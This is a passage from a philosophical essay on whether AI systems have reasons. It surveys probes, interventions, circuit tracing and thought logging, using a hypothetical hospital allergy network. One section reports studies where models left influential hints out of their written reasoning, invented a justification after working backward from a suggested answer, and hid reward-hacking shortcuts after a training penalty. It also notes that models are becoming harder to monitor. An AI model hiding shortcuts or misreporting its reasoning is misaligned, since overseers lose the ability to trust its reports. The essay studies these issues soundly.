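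Similar changes affected what the model wrote about the film *Titanic*. After a positive intervention, it called the film "definitely one of cinema's greatest achievements". After a negative one, in which Hornischer and Leitgeb set five positions to twenty times their means, it began "Based on varying interpretations and general sentiments based from reviews". This is more confused than hostile, although across 100 attempts a standard sentiment-scoring program did score the negative versions as more negative.

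### Almost anything can be a reason

If a neuron is a reason because its activations fit the formula, many other things are reasons too. Suppose the surnames of the four patients happen to have 7, 6, 4 and 4 letters. These numbers are the activations in the table with 5 added to each, and adding the same amount to every number doesn't change the formula's result. So surname length supports an allergy with a strength of 1.31, the same as the neuron.

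With 1,024 patients, this coincidence would probably disappear. But any quantity that varies supports some proposition, even if only the proposition that we are in the world where the quantity is highest. Even the neurons of an untrained network would have strengths. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many methods for interpreting networks, including some causal ones, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

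Hornischer and Leitgeb would probably reply that reasons are common and that their strength is what matters. Black clouds support many propositions, most of them weakly. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on an undemanding notion of a reason. The blog post *Nair on adding up reasons* considers evidence that a coin is biased 60 to 40 towards heads. The evidence raises the probability of heads (by the formula, it has a strength of 0.20), so in one sense it is a reason to believe that the coin will land heads. In another sense it clearly is not, because nobody should believe this on that basis.

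The strengths also depend on how each neuron is scaled. In the digit network, an engineer could double all the weights leading into a hidden neuron, along with its offset, and halve the weights leading out without changing any of the network's answers. But a neuron with the vector (2, 1, −1, −1) would then have (4, 2, −2, −2), and its strength for an allergy would rise from 1.31 to 2.72. Leitgeb's theory leaves the overall scale of strengths open, but it uses one scale for all reasons, not a separate one for each neuron. A neuron could therefore join or leave the top 20 without any change in its effect on the network's answers.

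### Activations the network never has

The interventions are meant to answer this worry by showing that the strongest neurons affect the output. Their weakness is that they change the activations by so much. Setting a neuron to m − 5a puts it 5a away from its mean. If a neuron has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a current activation of 2, its new value is −9, which is ten standard deviations below the mean. By default, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting networks, flags any changed activation that is more than two standard deviations from normal. Hornischer and Leitgeb do not report how many standard deviations their changes covered, or what happened when they made equally large changes to randomly chosen neurons.

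A large change can produce the predicted output by a route the network never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a tiny network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. Class A inputs always activate the first or second of its three hidden units, and the third stays at zero for every natural input. The experimenter takes a class B input and adds the average difference between the two classes. The network then outputs "A", as predicted. But for one of the two B inputs, the first two units stay at zero, and the output comes entirely from the third.

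As with the climber who lets go out of fright, the right result comes about in the wrong way, so it does not show how the network normally works. Smaller changes can also mislead. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping single activations between two natural inputs will usually, with enough swaps, produce combinations of activations that no natural input produces.

They do not conclude that such experiments are worthless. An unnatural change is harmless, for example, if the later layers are unaffected by the unnatural part, and whether a change matters depends on what the experimenter wants to show. Hornischer and Leitgeb could add that their target digits came up far more often than chance. This suggests that a neuron whose activations vary with a digit also tends to push the output towards that digit, though it is weaker evidence that the neuron does so when the network processes an ordinary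 image.

### Whose reason is it?

Suppose an engineer cuts all the connections leading out of the neuron in the table. Its activations on the four notes stay the same, so it still supports an allergy with a strength of 1.31, but it can no longer affect anything the assistant does. An engineer who looked at the neuron would have a reason to believe that the patient was allergic, but the neuron would not give the assistant a reason to believe it.

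Even when a neuron affects the output, what activates it can differ from what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that pushes a language model towards the word "John", both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel writer. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The vector that Hornischer and Leitgeb assign to a neuron likewise records when the neuron activates, and only the interventions connect that record to the output.

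The formula describes an observer's beliefs. In the experiments, the researchers set b to equal probabilities, and the network doesn't need to contain or update them. The worlds also include the correct labels, which the network never receives when it processes an image. Leitgeb's theory concerns normative reasons for belief, so it describes how a rational believer should respond to a reason. So far, that believer is the person analysing the network.

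The vector also covers all the worlds at once, whereas an agent acts in one of them. When the network reads note 3, which belongs to a patient with no allergy, the neuron's activation is −1. Its vector is still (2, 1, −1, −1), which by the formula supports an allergy. A pharmacist's reason for withholding a drug is the patient's allergy, not her own general tendency to notice allergies. Hornischer and Leitgeb could reply that their theory allows multiplying a reason by a number, so one could multiply the vector by the neuron's current activation. For note 3 this gives (−2, −1, 1, 1), which counts against an allergy with a strength of 1.19. That is a sensible repair, but it differs from the method they tested.

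They might also say that they never meant to show that networks have reasons of their own. They offer the method as a first step in the philosopher David Chalmers's programme of describing AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. But they describe having a reason for a proposition as one of these attitudes, and as something an agent needs in order to believe the proposition. Neurons can supply such attitudes only if the reasons are reasons for the network, and not only for whoever studies it.

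### From believing to doing

Even if the neuron gave the assistant a reason to believe that the patient is allergic, this would not be a motivating reason. The difference between explanatory and motivating reasons has a parallel for beliefs. *Epistemic Reasons II* mentions Jessie, whose brain lesion makes some beliefs pop into her head, although she has no reasons of her own for them. The neuron might likewise cause the assistant to have something like a belief without being the assistant's reason for it.

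Action depends on what an agent wants as well as on its evidence. A pharmacist and a poisoner could have exactly the same evidence that a patient is allergic to amoxicillin, but the pharmacist would withhold the drug and the poisoner would hand it over, because they want different things. The strength for "the patient is allergic", whatever its value, therefore doesn't determine which of them the assistant resembles.

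One could instead apply the formula to the proposition "the assistant withholds the amoxicillin". Hornischer and Leitgeb did something similar in a test of fairness, using a proposition about a network's own answer. They trained networks to predict from census data whether people in Alabama earned more than a certain amount, then compared how strongly the output neuron supported a high prediction for men and for women. But a neuron that strongly supports "the assistant withholds the amoxicillin" is only good evidence that the assistant will withhold it, just as a pharmacist's trembling hands might be good evidence that she is about to drop a bottle without being a consideration in favour of dropping it.

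Adding up reasons may not carry over to action either. A pharmacist should withhold a drug if either the patient is allergic to it or it is out of date, but she should hand over a prescription drug only if both a doctor has ordered it and it is safe. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (2023) argues that a model which adds up reasons for action can accommodate either kind of case, but not both. Leitgeb's theory may escape this problem because it is about belief, but anyone who extended it to what the assistant should do would have to address the problem.

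### Telling an allergy from a clinic

The method is still useful for finding out what a network has learned, for example whether the hospital's network detects allergies or one clinic's style. If the engineer tested the neuron only on notes 1 and 4, "the patient is allergic" and "the note is from the clinic" would be the same set of worlds, so the formula would give the same result for both. Adding notes 2 and 3 makes the two sets differ, and the neuron then supports an allergy much more strongly than the clinic. The calculation takes little computing, since it requires running the network on each note but no further training, and an engineer could repeat it for every neuron.

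It also depends less on single neurons than it first appears to. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that we can now understand most neurons one at a time. Chris Potts of Stanford regards this as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). If Potts's doubts are justified, the engineer can instead add up the vectors of a group of neurons and ask what the group supports.

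Once the engineer had found a promising neuron, she could test it more gently than Hornischer and Leitgeb did. While the network reads note 1, she could change the neuron's activation from 2 to −1, its value for note 3, which comes from the same clinic but concerns a patient with no allergy. If the network's score then fell below the 0.90 required for a premise, she would have some evidence that the neuron had helped keep amoxicillin from the patient in note 1 by carrying information about the allergy.

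## Finding out which considerations move a network

The engineer performs an intervention when she changes a neuron's activation and watches the allergy score. Researchers also use probes to detect what information the activations contain, and circuit tracing to follow an output back through the states that contributed to it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is more like asking the pharmacist why she withheld the drug than like examining her brain.

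None of these methods reveals a reason directly. A network can contain information about an allergy without using it, or use it in a way that has little to do with why allergies matter.

### Reading information with a probe

A probe is a small program that learns to predict one fact from a network's activations. Suppose the engineer runs the hospital's network on 2,000 notes, half of them from allergic patients, and records the activations of one layer for each note. She trains the probe on 1,500 of these records, telling it which patients are allergic, and tests it on the other 500. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Most probes only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so they can do little processing of their own. If the probe classifies 95 per cent of the 500 notes correctly, that layer contains information that separates allergic patients from the rest.

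Chalmers (2025) describes a well-known experiment in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to infer the state of the board from the network's activations. One probe could distinguish positions with a black tile on the square e4 from positions without one. The network had received only lists of moves, so it seems to have learned to keep track of the board.

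But as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. For example, the hospital's notes include patients' surnames, and a probe could probably recover a surname's first letter from an early layer, even though that letter has nothing to do with the score.

Probes also need correct labels. Anyone can check where the tiles are in a game of Othello, but it is harder to establish whether a patient is really allergic. The engineer's probe could also detect the clinic instead of the allergy, as she suspects the network does.

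Chance can also produce false discoveries. The researchers who found signs of emotion in a dead salmon had tested many small regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests. If the engineer tests 10,000 neurons, and each has a one in a thousand chance of appearing to detect allergies by luck, she should expect about ten false discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. One alternative is that training contributed nothing, which the engineer could test by training the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If that probe did almost as well, the original probe's success would be due more to the notes than to anything the network had learned.

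### Changing an activation

An intervention starts with an input, an internal state to change and a prediction about the output. In the Othello experiments, researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to that for a white one. The network then made moves that fit a board with a white tile there. This is much better evidence than the probe alone, since it suggests that the pattern carries information about the square and guides the next move.

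Researchers can also use interventions to find out where a network stores a fact. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, a language model:

1. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They recorded its activations.
2. They ran it again but disturbed the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer produced "Paris".
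3. They repeated the disturbed run, each time restoring the original activations in one place, to find out where this would bring "Paris" back.

Certain activations in a middle layer had the largest effect, apart from the last step before the output. The researchers then altered that layer so that the model would give "Rome" as the Eiffel Tower's location. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the change affected more than one phrase. But when later researchers gave such a model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome could complete that sentence too, so the experiment seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

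An intervention can mislead by having no effect, as well as by pushing activations far outside their normal range. Suppose the hospital's network responds both to the word "rash" and to a code on the drug chart, and either is enough to take the score above 0.90. If the engineer removes them one at a time, the allergy remains a premise both times, and she might conclude that neither matters. She would have to remove both together to find out that the network uses them. Likewise, if the woman who turned on her television had been moved by both the programme and her loneliness, and either would have been enough, taking away just one would not have stopped her.

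A successful intervention is evidence that a state helped to cause an output, which is what Davidson required of a reason. It does not show that the state counted in favour of the output from the system's point of view. An engineer could change a pharmacist's behaviour by sedating her, but the sedative would not be one of her reasons.

### Tracing a circuit

A researcher must already suspect that a consideration matters to test it with a probe or an intervention. Circuit tracing starts from an output instead. Because the layers of a large model are hard to read, researchers usually build a more readable stand-in. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) explains how to do this for GPT-2, an early language model. The method replaces each part of the model with a transcoder, a second network that learns to produce the same output using only a few active units, called features, at a time. In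 the transcoders that replace part of GPT-2's attention mechanism, which moves information between words, only about 10 to 20 features are active for each word or piece of a word.

Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. They then run one prompt through the stand-in and calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer. After dropping the weak connections, they have a diagram that leads from the words of the prompt to the output. Finally, they test the diagram by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

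Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. The model answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

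When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, and it is a good justification of the answer, but a faithful explanation would cite what actually produced the output. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide. Similarly, the shoppers who chose the item on the right and then praised its quality gave an explanation that made sense of their choice, but something else had produced it.

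The same study examined how the model writes rhyming verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the second line, so it had not left the choice of rhyme until the end. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added features for "green", it wrote a coherent line ending in "green".

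So the model's representation of a word it had not yet written influenced the words that led up to it. This looks more like doing one thing for the sake of another than the bridge agent's fixed route does, but it doesn't settle whether the model had an intention.

Circuit tracing has its own weaknesses. A stand-in can produce the same answer as the original by different steps, which is why the final interventions are important. The labels on its features are guesses by people or other models, and each diagram explains only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully break models down into understandable parts to work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

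### Does a single neuron have one job?

Stand-ins became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

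In October 2026 Cammarata argued that researchers had misread such cases. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

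These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This could be described as one job or several, but a researcher who ignored weak activations would count only one.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, reached a similar result by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. It may therefore be possible to interpret each neuron even though no single neuron contains the fact.

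Researchers now disagree mostly about how much this helps. Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire support the more optimistic view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that a researcher can ignore most neurons at any given moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

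Other researchers doubt that the results add much to the overall understanding of networks. *Media Monitor* quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as writing that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through neurons directly. If this works generally, researchers will sometimes be able to avoid using a stand-in and the error it can introduce.

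The dispute matters more for how easily we could find a network's reasons than for whether it has any. A pharmacist's belief about an allergy presumably involves many nerve cells, and nobody thinks this prevents it from being her reason. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what it represents. The vehicle for the content that a patient is allergic could be one neuron or a thousand. They also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, because the best division may depend on what a researcher wants to explain or control.

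### Recording what a system believes and wants

A perfect list of the concepts active in a network would still leave out most of what we want to know about its reasons. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active in a system that represents "kill humans" or in one that represents "don't kill humans". Likewise, "allergic" and "penicillin" could be active whether the note reports an allergy or rules one out. The system's attitude also matters, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

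Chalmers therefore argues for propositional interpretability, which explains a system in terms of its propositional attitudes. One of his two main reasons is that we already understand and predict people by what they believe and want, and it would be hard to understand AI systems without something similar. The other is that an explanation in terms of algorithms might predict everything a system did, but people would find it hard to follow and it would not tell them why the system acted.

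His central proposal is "thought logging", which means building a second system that keeps a running list of the first one's attitudes. His own example is a chess program. For the hospital assistant, a log might read:

- Judgement (probability 0.97): this patient is allergic to penicillins.
- Judgement: the rules forbid amoxicillin for this patient.
- Goal: dispense a drug that the rules do not forbid.
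- Action: dispense azithromycin.

An improved version would also try to log reasons, by linking an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial part in forming it. These links would be very useful, but they would not always mark reasons. For example, the log would link the depressed man's thought of fun to his thought of suffering, although he did not infer one from the other. Excluding that link would require an account of inference, and philosophers have not yet agreed on one.

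Chalmers compares the task to one that David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a real person, but we can know nearly all the facts about an AI system's computations. We would still need a theory that connects those facts to attitudes. Most theories appeal to information (what a state correlates with, which probes measure) or use (what the state leads the system to do, which interventions measure), and many now appeal to both.

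Chalmers admits several obstacles, and he expects the project to take decades:

- There is no complete theory of what gives a state its content. If externalists are right, facts about its computations will not be enough.
- A complete log could be infinite. Someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on. The log would have to include only active or important attitudes.
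- Probes and experiments like the one on the Eiffel Tower test one proposition at a time, and researchers must think of it beforehand. Methods that find features automatically can turn up unexpected concepts, but they do not yet show how a model combines them into propositions.
- Most current methods look for something like belief. It is not clear how to extend them to goals or probabilities.
- A sophisticated system might find ways to avoid having its thoughts logged.

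Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs, with a looser notion, the "generalized" propositional attitude. A thermostat has one when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Researchers can therefore proceed without first deciding whether AI systems have minds, but for the same reason, a successful log of a system's attitudes would not settle whether it has reasons in the sense that a pharmacist does.

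A log would also need some standard for what to enter as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should usually match the truth on matters about which the model has good information.
- Coherence: the states should fit together logically. If the model represents "the patient is allergic" as very likely, it should represent "the patient is not allergic" as unlikely.
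- Uniformity: the model should represent truth in the same way across different subjects. If a probe works for statements about allergies but fails for statements about kidneys, it may have found something peculiar to allergies.
- Use: the model should use the state in producing its outputs.

The hospital's network might do well on accuracy, but we can barely test it for coherence, because it has no output for "the patient is not allergic" that could conflict with its score. Researchers can test coherence much more fully in a language model that can respond to any sentence. These standards are sensible, and the use standard rules out cases like the surname, which a probe could recover even though it doesn't affect the output. But a state can meet the use standard by affecting the output in a way that doesn't make sense of it.

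### Written reasoning as testimony

A language model's written reasoning seems to avoid many of these difficulties because it is already in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. Chalmers compares it to a person thinking aloud. The written reasoning is best treated as testimony, which can be honest and useful but also mistaken, incomplete or deliberately misleading.

A witness in court describes events that are already over, but a model that reasons before it answers uses its own text as part of the input for what comes next, so the text can help cause the answer. Researchers can test this by altering a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 could not have helped cause the answer, because the model wrote it afterwards.

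In 2025 a team at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influences them. Chen, Benton and colleagues describe the experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*:

1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked the same question with a hint that pointed to a different option. For example, the prompt might mention that a Stanford professor favoured that option, or include hidden data that appeared to give the answer.
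3. They picked out the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint had probably caused the switch.
4. They checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not just due to brevity.

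The experiment does not show that written reasoning is usually useless. The models could have answered many of these questions without writing anything, so the text may have mattered less than it would in a long calculation. Leaving out a hint is also different from inventing a false reason, but Lindsey and colleagues found a case of invention in the Anthropic circuit study. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, so the answer was 4. (The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.) The traced circuit showed that the model had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested 4, although its text gave the 0.8 as a reason for the answer.

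Training can make this kind of testimony worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but does not work. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the beginning of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026).

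Words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common, so the model was not cheating less. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 11 unmentioned shortcuts at the start there were about 46 at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, but it gives a good reason not to treat a model's failure to mention a consideration as evidence that it had no influence.

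Newer models may also need to write less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better basic training and some design changes improve what models can work out without written reasoning. Other kinds of training can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Lindsey similarly notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, which is partly why Anthropic's team now puts more effort into inspecting activations directly.

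### An allergy and a line break

The hospital's network gives a score without an explanation the engineer could rely on. Suppose the hospital's form has a narrow box for allergies. When a patient has none, the nurse usually writes "none known", which fits on one line. "Rash after amoxicillin" takes two. The hospital scans its forms into text and keeps the line breaks. In the training notes, almost every entry with a second line described an allergy, so the network could do well in training by detecting the second line. Suppose this is all it learned to use.

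The network gives the patient's note a score of 0.97, and the patient is allergic. The prover derives its six lines, and the cabinet dispenses azithromycin. Everything the staff can see is correct.

The engineer can find the fault by varying the words and the layout separately. She types each of two entries on one line and then on two, and gets these scores:

| Entry in the allergy box | On one line | On two lines |
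|---|---|---|
| Rash after amoxicillin | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| None known, asked mother | 0.08 | 0.96 |

The score depends almost entirely on the line break. She might have missed this if she had only trained a probe, because an early layer could encode the words accurately even though nothing later in the network uses that information.

She can confirm this with two interventions while the network processes the patient's original note. First, she replaces the activations that the probe reads with those from "None known, asked mother", also on two lines, and the score stays at 0.96. She then restores the original activations and replaces those that register the second line with those from the one-line version of the same entry. The score falls to 0.12. Each replacement comes from a note very like the original, so it is less likely to put the network into a state it would never normally reach. The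 state that the probe reads meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy but not their standard of use.

This is a deviant causal chain in a machine. The words "rash after amoxicillin" support the conclusion that the patient is allergic, and they cause the network to reach it. But they do so only because they are too long for one line, just as the climber's thought caused him to let go only by frightening him. Any other long entry would have had the same effect. The engineer would not find the fault by looking for a damaged part, because every weight is doing what training made it do.

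In the climber's case, the causal chain goes wrong between his attitudes and his movement, whereas in the assistant's it goes wrong earlier, between the evidence and line 1 of the proof. Everything after line 1 works as the designers intended. A closer human comparison might be a pharmacist who comes to believe that a patient is allergic to a drug because he has a long surname. Her belief is badly founded, but she still withholds the drug because she believes he is allergic. We could say the same of the assistant only if line 1 is about allergies, which is harder to maintain now that we know the network responds to line breaks.

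The proof does not show any of this. The prover receives the statement that the patient is allergic to penicillins, with no record of how the network arrived at it, so the same six lines follow whether the network used the words or the line break. A second, independently written kernel would accept them too. A pharmacist who checked every premise by hand would also find nothing wrong, because this patient is allergic and line 1 is true. If the next patient's form had "None known, asked mother" on two lines, line 1 would be false. The pharmacist could catch that mistake by reading the form, but the proof would still be valid.

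## Whether a functional role is enough for having reasons

The hospital's network gave the right score because an entry ran onto a second line. The second line could be called the network's reason for the score, though a bad one, since the network relied on it. It could also be called only a cause, since nothing in the network treats a second line as a sign of anything.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend a view that supports the first answer. Their argument goes roughly like this:

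1. A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent relies on in acting, and that counts in favour of the action in the agent's eyes.
2. A consideration can count in favour of an action in an agent's eyes without the agent being aware of it. What matters is the part that the information plays in determining what the agent does.
3. Information in an AI system's input can play this part in determining its output.
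4. So an AI system can have motivating reasons.

They call this picture functional because it identifies reasons by what they do, and they acknowledge that it uses "motivating reason" more loosely than usual. Its notion of reasoning is equally undemanding, since it counts a system as reasoning if the system is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain premises. They take this notion from Boghossian's work on inference, although his account also includes the taking condition.

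Step 2 combines two claims. The first, that acting for a reason doesn't require awareness, is plausible. A driver deep in conversation may brake because a child has stepped off the kerb, without noticing that she has braked. The second is that for something to count in favour of an action, in an agent's eyes, is just for it to help determine that action. This does not follow from the first claim. If someone asked the driver about the child, she would agree at once that the child's stepping off the kerb was a reason to brake.

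The shoppers who tended to choose the item on the right are a harder case for the functional picture. The item's position regularly helped to determine their choice, but they would have denied that it counted in the item's favour. Position seems to be only an explanatory reason for what they did. So a motivating reason must play a more specific role than influencing the outcome, and anyone who defends the functional picture has to explain what that role is.

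### Herbert, April and the bribe

Baum and colleagues develop their view through a disagreement about hiring. Herbert, a personnel manager, uses an AI system that recommends applicants, but he makes the final decision. He puts April, a Black woman, among the top three, but the system ranks her only in its top ten. Herbert is impressed by her work experience, her grades from Yale, her foreign language skills and her time working abroad, but he knows these reasons are not conclusive.

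The system might be biased against Black women, or it might have detected something that Herbert missed, for instance that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. If he cannot find out which, his decision to keep or drop April will be arbitrary. He might also discriminate against her without being in a position to know it. Baum and colleagues argue that he would then be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, although these are two descriptions of the same action.

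If Herbert knew the system's reasons, he could work out where he and the system disagree. They might disagree about the facts, for example if he believes that April has more experience than the others and the system's data show that she has less. Or they might agree about the facts but disagree about what those facts favour.

Suppose the system and Herbert both have the information that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. Both treat the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree, much as learning that Eric can't recognise birds cancels his report about Tweety. The system also treats the bribe as a reason against hiring April, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, treats it as a reason to hire her, because it suggests that her family is rich and well connected.

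A simpler explanation would tell Herbert only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. That would not tell him whether the bribe cancelled the degree, counted against April, or both. Consider two invented systems that score applicants differently:

| Applicant | System 1: a bribe only cancels the degree | System 2: a bribe only counts against the applicant |
|---|---|---|
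| Yale, no bribe | 2 | 2 |
| Yale, after a bribe | 0 | 0 |
| Another university, no bribe | 0 | 0 |
| Another university, after a failed bribe to Yale | 0 | −2 |

Both systems would give April 0, and both would have given her 2 without the bribe. They differ only in the last row. The functional picture therefore implies that we can test for reasons by varying each piece of information, alone and in combination with others, and seeing what difference it makes. Such a test can distinguish a reason from something that cancels a reason, which most explanations of AI systems do not attempt to do.

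### Drawing reasons from a simpler model

Varying everything in a large network's input would take far too long, and the results might be too complicated to follow. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler system that behaves like the original for similar inputs, and attributing reasons to that. Their model for this is LIME, a widely used program for explaining single outputs. It works in four steps:

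1. It takes one output, such as the hospital network's 0.97 for "Rash after amoxicillin".
2. It makes many altered copies of the input and runs the network on each.
3. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results, and gives the copies most like the original more influence.
4. It reports the features with the largest weights.

The engineer's four scores for the allergy box are enough for a miniature version. Let W be 1 if the entry reports a rash and 0 if it says "None known, asked mother", and let L be 1 if the entry is on two lines and 0 if it is on one. If all four scores have equal influence, the best formula is

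score ≈ 0.085 + 0.02W + 0.87L

This matches every score to within 0.005, and it makes it easy to see that the scores depend on the layout and hardly at all on the words. Baum and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a network labels a picture "wolf" because it contains snow. They would call the snow the network's reason, and a person who learned of it could see that the network was making a mistake.

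But the weights the formula gives depend on which copies the program makes. Suppose the program deleted words from "Rash after amoxicillin" and refitted the remaining text to the box. "After amoxicillin" and "Rash after" would each take only one line, so the score would drop sharply each time. The formula would then give the words large weights, and the engineer would conclude that the network had responded to the rash.

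Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, doubt that LIME can provide motivating reasons. They imagine that a bank's network refuses Steve a loan. LIME finds a linear formula that would also have refused him, but it would generally find a different one for another applicant, because a straight line can match a curve at one point but not everywhere. They call such a formula a rationalisation. They think Steve should instead get normative reasons that justify the decision. They compare this to an appeals judge, who examines the reasons given in a ruling rather than what actually moved the trial judge.

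This is sensible advice about when to accept a decision, but we could follow it without finding out whether the bank's network had reasons. A perfectly accurate formula wouldn't settle that either, since we can write one for how fast ice melts, and ice doesn't melt for reasons. Baum and colleagues allow that some networks may contain no decision process in the relevant sense. They say we could still produce good enough explanations of such a system by interpreting its behaviour from outside. Those explanations might be very useful to Herbert, but they would be his way of making sense of the system.

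### The argument from success

In a later paper, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that some AI systems do have reasons, and that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. Their first premise is that people use these systems because they perform well.

The 2022 paper suggests one way to get from this premise to the conclusion. A system that works well in many different situations does so because it responds to the facts that favour its outputs, not just by luck. A good hiring system, for example, responds to an applicant's education. If such facts regularly lead a system to the outputs they favour, it seems natural to say that it produces the outputs for those reasons.

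The argument does exclude the hospital's network, which would fail on the first long entry that did not report an allergy. But working well is not enough for having reasons. Babic and colleagues mention paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Paracetamol doesn't adjust what it does to the facts of each case, but the immune system does. It distinguishes a huge variety of invaders and usually attacks the ones it would be good to attack, yet few people would say that a white blood cell has a reason for attacking. Evolution explains why the immune system's responses fit the facts, and training could explain why a network's responses do.

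Schmidt has a different reservation. The interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen 2025) discusses the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that human action involves two-way powers. For example, someone at an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or not, whereas a fragile glass has to break when something strikes it hard enough. Schmidt thinks that current AI systems plausibly lack two-way powers. If acting for a reason requires such a power, the functional picture leaves out something essential. Many philosophers would deny that it does require one, because they think people could act for reasons even if prior causes settled everything they did.

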